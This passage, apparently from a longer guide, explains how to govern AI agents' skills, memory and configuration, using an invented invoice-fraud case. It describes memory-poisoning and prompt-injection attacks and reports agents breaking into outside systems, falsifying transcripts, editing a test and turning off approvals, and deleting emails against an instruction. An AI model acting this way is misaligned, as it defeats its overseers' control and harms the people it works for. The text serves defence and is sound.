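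Metere ran the comparison in 27,000 simulations. It raised no alarms in the clean runs and caught every fault he inserted. He inserted only the four kinds of fault that the definition is bound to detect, so the result mainly confirms that the software implements the definition. It does not show how well a reviewer or a test run would identify a bad skill. In a second experiment, models from ten families wrote harmful and harmless requests for agents connected to messaging services. The open-source version blocked 76.3% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Metere attributes the misses to requests that contained no real fault. He works for Enclawed, and the design comes from its software.

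### Dependencies and what Bhardwaj proves

A reviewed skill may rely on other skills that nobody has reviewed. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a tool that checks skills before installation and selects a compatible set of versions.

Suppose version 2.0 of the report skill needs a chart-making skill, version 1.2 or later. Chart-maker 1.2 uses only files, but 1.3 also connects to the internet, which the wholesaler's policy forbids. Let R stand for installing the report skill, A for chart-maker 1.2 and B for chart-maker 1.3. With ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the requirements are

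R ∧ (¬R ∨ A ∨ B) ∧ (¬A ∨ ¬B) ∧ ¬B.

The first part is the request for the report skill, the second is that skill's dependency on a chart-maker, the third allows at most one version, and the last applies the policy. The only solution is to install the report skill with chart-maker 1.2. An ordinary package manager has no equivalent of the policy part, so it might well pick the newer version. If no combination works, the solver can report which requirements conflict.

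SkillFortify writes the solution to a lockfile, which lists each skill's exact version and content hash. Bhardwaj proves that the formula has a solution if and only if some set of versions satisfies all the dependency, conflict and capability rules. The proof takes the lists of dependencies and capabilities as given. If chart-maker 1.2 also uses the internet but its entry omits this, the solver will still choose it.

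A second proof concerns those capabilities. SkillFortify looks through a skill's commands, code and settings, and infers a level of access (none, read, write or admin) for each of eight resources, including files, the network and the shell. If the skill has declared its own levels, the tool checks that

inferred(r) ≤ declared(r) for every resource r.

Bhardwaj proves that a skill that passes SkillFortify's check cannot do more than it declares when it runs, but only for the operations that the tool can extract from the skill's files. The proof doesn't cover commands that a script assembles while running, or anything the model does because of how it interprets the instructions. Another theorem describes what a sandbox would guarantee at run time, but SkillFortify doesn't include that sandbox.

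The levels are also coarse. "Read files" covers the reports folder and the payroll folder, so the report skill could pass the check and read both. To confine the skill to one folder, the wholesaler would need a path-specific rule like Metere's and something to enforce it.

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 skills that he generated, half of them malicious. It caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills and flagged none of the harmless ones. He cautions that he designed the harmless ones to contain no suspicious behaviour, whereas real skills often run programs and use the network. Simple pattern matching made all 250 detections, and a more elaborate analysis of how data flows through a skill added none. The tool missed all eight cases of dependency confusion, which nobody can detect from a skill's own files, so a private catalogue remains necessary. SkillFortify's solver handled artificial sets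 of 1,000 skills in a median of 27 milliseconds, so computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle.

SkillFortify can also produce an Agent Skill Bill of Materials. For each installed skill, this document lists:

- the name, version, format and content hash
- the declared permissions
- the other skills it depends on
- a trust score and information about its origin
- known vulnerabilities and findings from the analysis

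If someone discovers a flaw in chart-maker 1.2, the wholesaler can search the document for every skill that relies on it, directly or through another skill. The document uses CycloneDX, an existing format for software inventories, so security teams can read it with tools they may already have. It doesn't cover the agent's other sources and tools. It also repeats whatever the declarations contain, so an entry that looks accurate may still understate what a skill does.

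### Skills that agents write for themselves

Some agents turn their own completed tasks into skills, so a procedure can enter use without anyone writing or requesting it. MemoryGraft, a 2025 attack by Srivastava and He, exploits agents that learn this way. According to Lin and colleagues, the attacker plants a false record of a past success in material the agent takes in. When the agent later gets a similar task, it retrieves the record and follows the procedure because it appears to have worked before. The attack needs no trigger phrase. At the wholesaler, a planted record might describe a supplier report that someone finished quickly by skipping the comparison with the bank statement. The record would contain no false fact about any supplier, so a check for contradictions would not catch it.

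One defence is to learn only from runs whose success a person or system other than the agent has confirmed. Zep Agent Skills, a commercial service, works this way, according to its makers' paper *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026). The harness records each attempt at a task as a trace, with its events in order and the outcome the agent reported. The service separately stores how strongly that outcome has been verified. An agent can supply only the weakest kind of verification. Stronger kinds must come from a registered tool or outside system, or a person with permission to judge outcomes. A failed attempt and its successful retry count as one piece of evidence, so an agent can't build support for a procedure by repeating itself.

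One model then proposes a skill from the verified traces, and a second checks the proposal against the evidence. Each field of the skill, such as a step or a stopping condition, cites the events that support it. Ordinary software checks the output of both models. The skill stays out of search results until it passes scans and an admission policy, which can require a human reviewer. The reviewer sees the citations, but the agent gets a SKILL.md without them. Each version is permanent, and restoring an old one creates a new version, so the history stays complete.

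A planted document that describes a success would not count as a verified trace. But if an agent followed the planted procedure once and an outside system confirmed that this produced a report, the trace and its citations would be genuine. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that the service authenticates where a verification came from without proving that it is true. The wholesaler would need a stronger test of success than the report's existence, such as whether its totals match the bank statement. The service also admits skills without running them, so the wholesaler should still do its own test runs.

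Zep keeps each agent's traces and skills in a namespace. If the accounts agent has learned to write supplier reports and the sales team wants the same skill, Lin and colleagues explain that the skill has to be admitted again to the sales namespace. The traces show why the procedure worked for accounts, but they don't establish that the sales agent may read the files it uses. If someone deletes a trace that a skill cites, Zep withdraws the skill from search until it has repaired it.

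Chalef and colleagues had a strong model solve benchmark tasks, compiled skills from its verified runs, and gave them to three weaker models. The weaker models' pass rates on the same tasks rose by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points, mostly on tasks the strong model had solved. This suggests an organisation could solve a task once with an expensive model and repeat it with a cheaper one. The main tests did not measure whether the skills help with new tasks, and the gains are not evidence of resistance to attack.

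### What approval costs

The time spent on review has to be set against the interruptions it prevents. If a review takes h seconds and staff spend t seconds on each approval request, a review that removes n requests saves time when

h < n × t.

Suppose a different skill sends payment reminders, staff use it 400 times a month, and each use would otherwise prompt one request. A two-hour review saves time within the first month if each request takes more than 18 seconds. If the author edits the skill every week and each edit needs another two-hour review, that threshold rises to 72 seconds. Metere's rule can therefore take up a lot of time when edits are small and frequent. The wholesaler could combine the edits into one monthly version, but an urgent correction would need a faster route, such as withdrawing the skill the same day and writing reminders by hand until a new version passes review.

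Review also delays useful work. A skill that an agent has learned may wait days for a person to read it, and an employee who needs it sooner may paste a stranger's instructions into the chat instead. Those instructions would bypass the catalogue, signature and version check, but a limit on the agent's tools would still apply because it doesn't depend on how the instructions arrived.

Current products leave many of these choices to the customer. Anthropic advises users to "only install Skills from trusted sources" (quoted by Li and colleagues), and Zep lets customers set, for each namespace, whether a person must review new skills. A skill that can send email or pay suppliers needs a much closer review, even if a colleague wrote it, than a stranger's skill that formats reports in a container with one folder, for which a short review might be enough.

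## When a change in context calls for different controls

A reviewer who approves a skill or source usually looks only at that item. The wholesaler also has to decide whether the agent's whole control profile (its permissions, approvals, monitoring and separation) is still suitable once the item is in place.

Authority drift is a change in what a deployed agent can do, or be led to do, that no one specifically approved. Dutta and Moharir (2026) point out in *AgentRiskBOM* that drift can occur while the model, code and list of software components look unchanged, for example when an agent gains persistent memory. Their definition covers what an agent is "able or permitted to do". It should also cover what outsiders can lead the agent to do, because more people can gain influence over how an agent uses its permissions even if the permissions stay the same.

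### What an approval covers

The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) attaches each approval to a deployment rather than a product. It identifies a deployment by at least its model version, harness and settings, tools, credentials, operating environment, accountable owner, and the time when that configuration was in force. By this standard, an agent with read-only access in a test environment and the same product with live credentials need separate evidence.

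The harness alone can change how safely a model behaves. Gertler and colleagues cite a test that OpenAI developed after its agents broke into outside systems in July 2026. The models' measured tendency to attack systems outside their task could be more than 100 times lower when they ran with a production harness and system prompt instead of the research set-up. The result is preliminary, comes from the developer and applies to one test, but it is a good reason not to assume that an approval for one harness holds for another.

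Hsu and colleagues' minimum list has no separate entries for stored memories or skills. The wholesaler should record both, along with the agent's context sources and who can write to them. It should also record what the person approving payments sees, since the approval step relies on that person being able to catch a mistake.

A genuine approval can be out of date by the time an agent acts on it. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, therefore proposes tying each approval to an exact version of the work and of the policy, and checking both again immediately before the agent acts. Koch designed this for engineering work such as releasing software, but the same check could work for payments.

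### The invoice agent before and after

At first, the wholesaler's invoice agent read only a supplier database. The purchasing team entered invoices and bank details there, and nobody else could edit it. The agent drafted payments, and someone in accounts checked each draft against the order before releasing the money.

The wholesaler then connects the accounts mailbox, so the agent can read invoices as they arrive, and turns on a memory of supplier details. The agent can still only draft payments. But a thief can now email a new account number for Marsh Timber, the agent can save it, and a later draft can have the right supplier and amount but the wrong account. The employee in accounts sees that the amount matches the order and approves the draft.

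| Part of the profile | Before | After | Control to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can put text in front of the model | The purchasing team | Also anyone who can email accounts | Accept mail only from suppliers on file, and don't let the agent send any |
| Possible sources of the payee's account number | The supplier database | Also an email or a stored note | Have the payment tool take the number from the database, never from the model |
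| Material kept between sessions | None | Notes on suppliers | Allow delivery dates but not bank details |
| Payment permission | Draft only | Draft only | None |
| What the approver sees | Supplier, amount and order | The same | Show the account number, its source and any change since the last payment |
| What sets off an alert | Duplicates and wrong amounts | The same | Add any payment to a new account |

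Taking the account number from the database helps most, because an email then can't change the payee even if it misleads the model. The thief would have to get past the purchasing team, which should make the phone check described earlier before editing a record. The agent could still draft a payment for a false invoice, so the human approval is still necessary.

A review of permissions alone would not have led to any action, because the invoice agent's credential for drafting payments is equally valid before and after the change. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take.

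### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. EchoLeak, the attack on Copilot described earlier, used all three and sent data out through an image address. Data can also leave through web requests and links that the user clicks.

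Willison shares the MCP maintainers' concern about users combining servers, but one GitHub server could by itself read public reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish changes. He has little faith in products that claim to catch 95% of attacks and considers that rate a failing grade in web security, so he advises users to avoid combining these three capabilities at all.

Before the change, the invoice agent had access to private data but neither of the trifecta's other two capabilities. The mailbox adds untrusted content. If the connector can also send mail, the agent has all three, and an email could get it to send out the supplier list. A read-only connector prevents this, provided the agent has no other way to send data. It doesn't prevent the diverted payment, because the trifecta covers theft of data, not money.

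Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers more kinds of harm. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three within a session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session, the agent needs supervision, such as human approval. "Change state" includes making a payment, so the rule applies to the thief's plan.

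But the invoice agent passes the rule because it moves no money without approval. Meta likewise counts an email assistant as having A and B but not C if it sends a message only after a person has checked it. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram from Meta that labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe". Yet an approver who looks only at amounts will release the thief's payment. The rule correctly identifies the mailbox as an important change, but it doesn't show whether the existing approval is good enough. Meta acknowledges that people may confirm warnings blindly, and that the rule doesn't address agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges.

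Memory creates a larger gap, because the rule applies to one session and treats a fresh context window as a new start. If the agent saves the thief's account number in March, a session in October that opens no email appears to have only B and C. The rule would then allow the agent to pay without supervision, even though the saved note is an untrustworthy input. Applying the rule to an agent with memory therefore requires counting notes from untrusted sources as property A, which depends on the origin labels described earlier.

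### Recording a configuration so that changes show

To tell whether a change matters, an organisation needs a description of what it approved. Dutta and Moharir's AgentRiskBOM is a structured file that holds this description. It resembles the skill inventory in the previous section but covers the whole agent, including its tools and their side effects, data sources, memory, credentials, approval gates, logs and links to other agents. Software compares a new version's file with the old one, lists the differences and calculates a risk score from six inputs, including the agent's autonomy, its most dangerous tool and how long its memory lasts.

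Dutta and Moharir wrote files for 13 open-source agents, including OpenHands and AutoGPT, and used 52 risk scenarios to check whether the files contained the information a reviewer would need. They then made 33 changes to the files, such as adding a tool, removing an approval or extending memory. The software correctly identified the type of change every time, as a comparison of labelled fields should. The researchers don't claim that it finds unknown weaknesses.

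The scores are less dependable. A second formula ranked the agents in a similar order (rank correlation 0.73), but it gave an agent the same label as the first, such as "Moderate" or "High", only 46% of the time. A company could use the score to choose which agent to review first, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether an agent passes. The audit results are more useful. Coding agents averaged 34.6 and document-retrieval agents 21.0 on a 100-point scale for how well investigators could reconstruct an incident.

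The comparison also relies on people to keep the file accurate. Suppose the purchasing team opens a website where suppliers can edit their own bank details. The agent still reads the same database with the same permission, so its file won't change unless someone remembers to update the database's trust label.

AgentRiskBOM compares versions, but an agent's configuration can also change during a run. Gertler and colleagues propose recording what ships in a release, which parts may change, the configuration when a run begins, each material change, and the configuration and outcome at the end. A change is material if it alters the configuration of any of their eight harness components, the model, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. The record of each material change includes the old and new values, who or what requested the change, who authorised it, how long it lasted and whether anyone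 reversed it.

The record helps when several small changes add up, because someone who sees only one of them might not notice how much control has been lost. Gertler and colleagues call this "progressive envelope degradation". In their example, an agent edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write, and then turns off the approval requirement for that tool.

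An agent that can turn off an approval might also be able to leave that fact out of the record. The record therefore has to be kept somewhere the agent can't write to, and someone has to compare it with settings observed independently. In the July incident, investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated; some recorded commands differed from those the agents had run. Gertler and colleagues' sample entry, based on Claude Code's documentation, indicates that Claude Code doesn't produce the run-level records by itself and that its logs allow only a partial reconstruction of them.

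Hsu and colleagues' Agent Reliability Profile goes further by stating when an approval stops being valid. It sets out the scope of the claim for a deployment D as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C),

where T is the agent's level of autonomy, O is the setting in which it works, A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. For the invoice agent, A⁺ would include drafting and A⁻ would include moving funds. If the agent operates outside any part of S(D), the claim no longer holds.

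Each Profile also lists changes that would ordinarily void it, such as a new setting, a more consequential kind of action, the loss of a critical control, new routes for delegation between agents, or a model or harness update that could alter tested behaviour. Other changes need only a partial retest or have no effect. The draft describes the method but reports no trial of it.

Unlike the other proposals, the Profile accounts for how people behave. At the T2 level of autonomy, a person approves every material action and sees the specific resource it will affect. If the logs show that people approve everything reflexively, Hsu and colleagues move the agent to T3, where it handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. They suggest checking how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject a draft, and occasionally inserting a wrong but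 harmless proposal to see who catches it. The wholesaler could insert a draft with an altered account number and stop it before it reached the bank.

Applied to the invoice agent, the three proposals would probably give these results:

| Change | AgentRiskBOM | Harness record | Reliability Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone connects the mailbox | New tool and data source | Material change | Void, if the mailbox counts as a new setting |
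| Someone switches on memory | Longer-lasting memory | Material change | Void, if memory could alter tested behaviour |
| The agent saves a false account number | No difference | No change in configuration | Not on the list |
| The approver stops reading drafts | No difference | No change in configuration | Agent moves to T3 |

### Changes nobody requests

None of the three reliably shows the false note, because they describe how memory is set up, not what each entry contains. Other changes also happen without a request for anyone to review. In 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for three of its subscription plans, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Claude Code interrupts its user less often in this mode, so a customer that relied on those interruptions could have lost a control without changing a setting.

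#### Memories that add up

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that the main risk in a persistent agent is a series of reasonable updates that together produce behaviour nobody authorised. Tallam divides an agent into five layers: its original training, its later safety training, its written self-description, its memory, and any changes it makes to its own weights. A simple score compares how hard each layer is to govern:

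g = μ × c × (1 − r) ÷ (o + ε),

where μ is how often the layer changes, c how strongly it affects other behaviour, r how easily people can reverse it, and o how easily they can observe it. The small constant ε avoids division by zero. With Tallam's illustrative values, memory scores 0.61 and the self-description 0.02, although the self-description changes more often, because people can read it and restore it. These values are guesses, so the formula is better for organising a discussion than for measuring an agent.

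In a small experiment, Tallam changed an agent's self-description from careful to decisive, let it store memories from users who asked for quick answers, and then restored the careful description. On a seven-point scale, decisive behaviour rose from 2.0 to 7.0 and fell back only to 5.4. The share of the shift that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The experiment used one older model, GPT-4.1 mini, and five tasks. The stored memories were explicit requests for speed, so an agent that kept acting on them was arguably doing as its users had asked. Tallam didn't test the careful description with memories formed under it, so it isn't clear how much the edited description contributed. Even so, restoring an instruction file doesn't remove what the agent saved under the version being replaced.

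One of the five tasks concerned an odd payment request just below the threshold for manual checks. At the wholesaler, staff might tell the agent several times not to hold up Marsh Timber's invoices. Each request would be sensible on its own, but after enough of them the agent might stop mentioning a changed account number. Tallam recommends comparing behaviour with a baseline over time instead of reviewing edits one by one. The wholesaler could test the agent on the same twenty invoices every month, using a copy of its current memory.

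There is little evidence on this kind of gradual change. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reviewed 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that accumulate across sessions. The memory tests described earlier mostly use planted entries rather than ordinary preferences that build up over time.

#### Rules lost in compaction

Compaction can remove a rule in the middle of a task. In February 2026, Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She asked it to suggest what to delete or archive and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent began deleting messages anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and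 had to run to her computer, she wrote in a 23 February post reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*.

Yue said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. The arrangement had worked on a small practice inbox. She also said she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and might have missed one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* presents the account as Yue's own report and describes the deletion as attempted. Compaction is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

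Controlled tests show that compaction can have this effect. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, followed by ordinary work and then a request that broke the rule. No model broke the rule while it was in view. After one compaction, they broke it 30% of the time on average, from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. There were no violations in cases where a judge model found that the rule had survived in the summary, and the violation rate was 38% where it found that the rule had been lost. The cases it judged also included deliberate attacks on the summary.

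Violations of a company's own policies, such as the spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of general safety norms, which models tend to respect without being told, rose by only 6. In a smaller test with three models, the increase also depended on where the rule appeared. Violations rose by 50 points if the rule came from the user, 45 if it came from memory and 33 if it came from a tool. They did not rise if the rule was in the system message, which compaction preserved.

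Chen's tests deliberately used tight limits on summary length, so they probably overstate the problem for looser limits. The violation rate was 7% with a 300-word limit and 28% with a 15-word limit. The model that writes the summary matters more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% of the time with DeepSeek's. A company that switches to a cheaper model for summaries may therefore need to retest its agent, even if the agent's main model hasn't changed.

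Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied longer tasks with frontier models. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first compaction summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two. In real sessions between programmers and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent won't necessarily break a rule that is missing from its summary, and the program-building test covered only two programs.

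Performance tests may not reveal that compaction has dropped a rule. Salle and colleagues found that earlier and more frequent compaction barely changed scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to test. The agents could reread their work from files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that nobody can detect such errors from the compacted text alone. The harness needs a separate copy of the rules to compare with that text.

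Chen proposes keeping that copy outside the summary and putting it back after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main test, although Chen also reports cases where simple versions fail. If the payment software enforces the wholesaler's rule about payments above £5,000, the rule doesn't depend on this remedy.

### Sorting changes by the review they need

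The wholesaler could sort changes by how they affect what the agent can reach and who can influence it. If every change voided the whole approval, the wholesaler would have to review its agent constantly.

A change needs a full review if it lets someone new put material in front of the agent, if it gives the agent new data, a new kind of action or a new recipient, or if it weakens a control. It needs a retest if those limits stay the same but the agent may behave differently within them. It can go through automatically if an earlier review allowed that kind of change and software can check that it fits. If it is unclear which category applies, the wholesaler should choose the stricter one. Koch similarly widens retesting for higher-risk work when it isn't fully known what depends on a change.

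| Change at the wholesaler | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves a delivery date from a supplier's email | Automatic | The review of memory allowed delivery dates |
| The purchasing team adds a supplier | Automatic | The same people control the payee |
| A new model version arrives | Retest | It may respond differently to the same invoices |
| A different model writes the compaction summaries | Retest | It may leave out different rules |
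| The agent gains a mailbox | Full review | Outsiders can write to it |
| Suppliers can edit their own bank details | Full review | Outsiders can change the payee directly |
| Drafts below £500 no longer need approval | Full review | A control has gone |

For the retest, the wholesaler can keep a fixed set of cases with known correct results, so that a person needs to read only the cases that fail. One might contain a changed account number, another a hidden instruction, and a third a payment above £5,000 at the end of a session long enough to trigger compaction. Yue's practice inbox was too small for this kind of test.

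To compare the burden, let n be the number of changes in a month and t the hours each takes, with the subscripts r for retests and f for full reviews. The monthly cost is

nᵣtᵣ + n_f t_f.

Suppose the agent has 300 automatic changes, ten that need a half-hour retest, and one that needs a 16-hour review. Staff would spend 21 hours on these, compared with 311 if they spent an hour on every change. In this invented example, nearly all the saving comes from the automatic changes, so mistakes in that category matter most. A false delivery date will sometimes get through, which the wholesaler can accept because a delivery date can't redirect a payment.

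Sorting works only for changes that someone notices. Nobody submits a request when memories accumulate, approvals become reflexive or a vendor changes its default settings, so the wholesaler also needs scheduled checks. Each month, it could run the test invoices with current memory, give the approver a deliberately wrong draft, and compare the agent's live settings with the approved ones. Hsu and colleagues mention the option of cancelling every Profile after a set number of days unless someone renews it with fresh evidence. A short period would bring back constant re-approval, but passing the monthly tests could renew the approval. The wholesaler would still want an occasional full review, since the tests cover only problems someone has thought of.

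Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a platform has its own Profile, and a material change to the platform voids the Profile of every agent built on it. If a software company rents the agent to many merchants, one update to compaction could require every merchant to retest on the same day. The scheme therefore requires platforms to track which components depend on which, so that an update affects only the agents that use the changed part. The company could also test the shared software once and leave each merchant to test its own rules.

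If full reviews remain frequent, the agent may have too many jobs. The wholesaler could use one agent to read the mailbox and copy invoice numbers, amounts and dates into a form, and another to draft payments from the form and the supplier database. Changes to the mailbox would then mostly affect an agent that can't draft payments, provided the form has no field for a bank account.

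## Auditing, rolling back and deleting stored state

Even a well-chosen control profile will sometimes fail. Suppose the email about Marsh Timber's new bank account arrived on 1 October, and the wholesaler paid £4,200 into that account on 8 October. On 20 October Marsh Timber phones to ask why its invoice is unpaid. The email was fraudulent, and the agent has been using the note made from it for nearly three weeks. Staff need to find out why the agent drafted the payment, and remove the note and everything derived from it without losing the agent's useful work since then.

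### What to log

The payment shows which account number the agent used but not why. Finding the false note in memory doesn't settle the matter, because the agent may never have recalled it. The log has to follow each item from storage to action:

| What to record | Entry for the payment on 8 October | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible items | The 40 notes that policy allowed for this request | Whether a rule should have excluded the false note |
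| Retrieved items | Six notes about Marsh Timber, with their ranks | Whether the search favoured the false note over the correct one |
| Items that reached the model | Four of the six, after the harness trimmed the context | Whether the model saw the old account number at all |
| Versions | Each note, the model, the harness, the skill and the policy | Whether staff are reading the same text the model read |
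| Action | The draft, who approved it and the bank's reply | What needs repair outside memory |

The harness can record which versions of the memory and the policy applied to each request, then reconstruct the list of eligible items if someone needs it. Storing the full list for every request would take a lot of space.

The log should also record any conflict between the notes, such as two account numbers for one supplier, and how the harness resolved it. Completed checks should be logged independently of the agent's memory, because the agent might skip a phone call if a note says the accounts team has already confirmed the number by phone. One proposed defence, Proof-of-Execution Memory, looks for a receipt from the trusted software that carries out actions before it lets the agent skip a check.

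The text in the log may not fully explain a decision. Some systems save a model's internal calculations on text it has already processed, to avoid repeating them. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which reusing saved calculations could lead to a different decision from recomputing them from the same visible text. An auditor therefore needs to know which inputs and model produced any saved state.

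The agent must not be able to edit the log. A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so if an old entry is changed, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory system with such a log. In the paper's own tests, a governed write took a median of 10.43 milliseconds, mostly for an encrypted journal that protects the data in a crash. Two of the governance steps together took less than 0.05 milliseconds. Speed is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than storage and privacy.

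### Five requirements for governed memory

Lin and colleagues propose Verifiable Memory Governance (VMG), a specification with five requirements for Mₜ, the contents of memory at time t. Earlier sections gave the formulas for write authorisation (each item has a known source with permission to write it) and principal-scoped retrieval (a search returns only what the requester may currently read). The other three requirements concern provenance, rollback and forgetting.

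**Provenance visibility.** For every item m in Mₜ,

Queryable(m) and LineageComplete(m).

An authorised auditor can look up a stored item's provenance record, which identifies the original events and every earlier version the item depends on.

**Rollback.** For every recovery point t₀ that the organisation has kept and may use,

L(rollback(Mₜ, t₀)) = Pₜ(L(Mₜ₀)).

L is the live memory the agent can use, not the audit log. Pₜ applies today's deletions and access rules. A rollback to 30 September should therefore restore that day's live memory, except for anything staff have since deleted or restricted.

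**Verified forgetting.** For every deletion target X, with questions q drawn from a chosen set Q_X,

Pr[Expose_X(q, F_X(Mₜ)) = 1] ≤ ε.

F_X is the deletion of X, and Expose_X equals 1 if a question still recovers X afterwards. The probability of recovery must not exceed ε, which the tester sets in advance. If 300 independent questions all fail to recover X, the tester can be 95% confident that the probability is below 1% for questions of that kind. The tester must also show that X was in memory or recoverable before the deletion, because otherwise a failure to recover it doesn't show that the deletion worked.

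A system has to meet all five requirements at once. An agent that remembers nothing could do this easily, so Lin and colleagues add a test of usefulness:

U ≥ u_min > U_∅.

U is the governed agent's score on permitted tasks that depend on memory, and u_min is the lowest acceptable score. U_∅ is the same agent's score with the same tools but with the relevant memory disabled. Suppose the wholesaler's agent handles 70% of test invoices correctly without memory, and the wholesaler sets a minimum of 85%. If strict filters reduce the governed agent's score to 72%, it fails, even though it does slightly better than it would without memory.

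VMG is a proposed specification, and Lin and colleagues do not demonstrate a system that satisfies it. Their survey compares two memory products, Mem0 and MemOS, using papers that describe them. The Mem0 paper does not specify dedicated write authorisation or rollback procedures. The MemOS paper describes provenance, access scopes and snapshots, but these would still need testing under attack. Several members of Lin's team work for MemTensor, a memory vendor, and some of the team also co-wrote the MemOS paper.

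Meeting the formulas also isn't enough if the policy behind them is poor. If the wholesaler's policy let any supplier's email update bank details, the false note would satisfy write authorisation.

### Working through the incident

#### Finding the note and stopping its use

Staff can start with the payment. The log lists the notes that reached the model. One of them contains the new account number, and its provenance leads to the email of 1 October. Staff should also search the whole memory for that number, because an employee may have pasted it into a chat, and the resulting note would have no recorded link to the email.

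The next step is to block the note and everything derived from it before anyone decides what to delete. Otherwise the agent could write more notes based on the false one while staff investigate. Staff should also block payments to the account in the payment software, because that works even if they haven't found every note.

#### Tracing what came from it

The agent may have copied the number into a profile of Marsh Timber, a summary of October's payments and a skill for paying timber merchants. Removing the original note would leave all three copies in place.

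*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in an agent that wrote its own skills. The agent attempted 50 command-line tasks in each of five rounds. After each round it wrote new skills, and it could see its existing ones as it did so. Its success rate rose to 62.3% in the third round, when it had 105 skills, and fell to 50.0% by the fifth, when it had 179.

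Removing the eight skills identified as harmful recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost. Removing them along with all their descendants recovered 6.7 points, but this required lineage records that existing skill libraries do not keep. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a tool for managing versions of code, had led to two more skills. Both remained after the original was removed, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks.

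The agent produced these faults without any attacker. With only 50 tasks, a gain of 1.7 points is less than one task and the margins of error are wide, so the exact split between sources and descendants is uncertain.

Shang and colleagues conclude that no later clean-up can restore the agent's earlier state. This seems too strong, because a saved copy of the third-round library would contain the same 105 skills and should work about as well as before, though the agent would lose the skills it had learned since. Their results are better evidence that bad skills are hard to pick out of a library, which makes saved versions more valuable.

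#### Restoring a clean version

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of an agent's whole memory at every write. An employee can choose a version by its identifier or ask in plain language, for example, to go back to before the Marsh Timber account changed. The software compares the request with short descriptions of each version's changes, ranks the matches and restores one. From then on, the agent reads only from the restored memory.

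Su and colleagues tested whether, after a rollback, an agent could answer questions and summarise its history as if the later updates had never happened. They report a substantial improvement over methods that relied only on prompts or only on retrieval. An employee should confirm the version before a rollback, since "before the account changed" could match several versions. The harness should also restrict who can request a rollback, because an attacker could use one to restore a false account number that staff had corrected. ChronoMem rolls back memory for one user of one application at a time, so a copy stored for a colleague would need a separate repair.

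#### Keeping later work

Restoring the memory to its 30 September state removes the false note, but it also removes nearly three weeks of delivery dates and a supplier's genuine change of address. Google's Vertex AI can restore a single memory to an earlier revision, according to Su and colleagues. That would keep the later updates but leave the false number in the supplier profile.

Lin and colleagues describe two methods that try to avoid both problems. The first traces which memories affected which actions, keeps anything with independent support, and redoes only the affected steps. This improved immediate recovery and reduced the work it took, although some faults came back. The second returns to a point before the bad event and replays later events without it, but this requires software that can repeat a run reliably.

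The wholesaler could restore the September snapshot in a separate copy, then add back each later item whose lineage doesn't include the fraudulent email. The agent would rewrite the October summary from the remaining sources. Staff would need to manually check any item with incomplete lineage.

#### Payments and emails already sent

None of these methods recovers the £4,200. ChronoMem excludes effects outside memory, so the wholesaler has to handle them separately. Staff should use the log to list every payment and message that relied on the false note. They would ask the bank to try to recall the money, pay the real Marsh Timber, and send a correction to anyone who received the false account number. Before replaying any later events, they must disconnect the tools that send emails and draft payments, or the agent may repeat those actions.

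A rollback can also cause new mistakes. With its memory restored to 30 September, the agent has no record of the invoices the wholesaler has paid in October and could draft the same payments again. It therefore has to check the accounts system, which staff have not rolled back, before it drafts anything.

### How an old snapshot can revive deleted data

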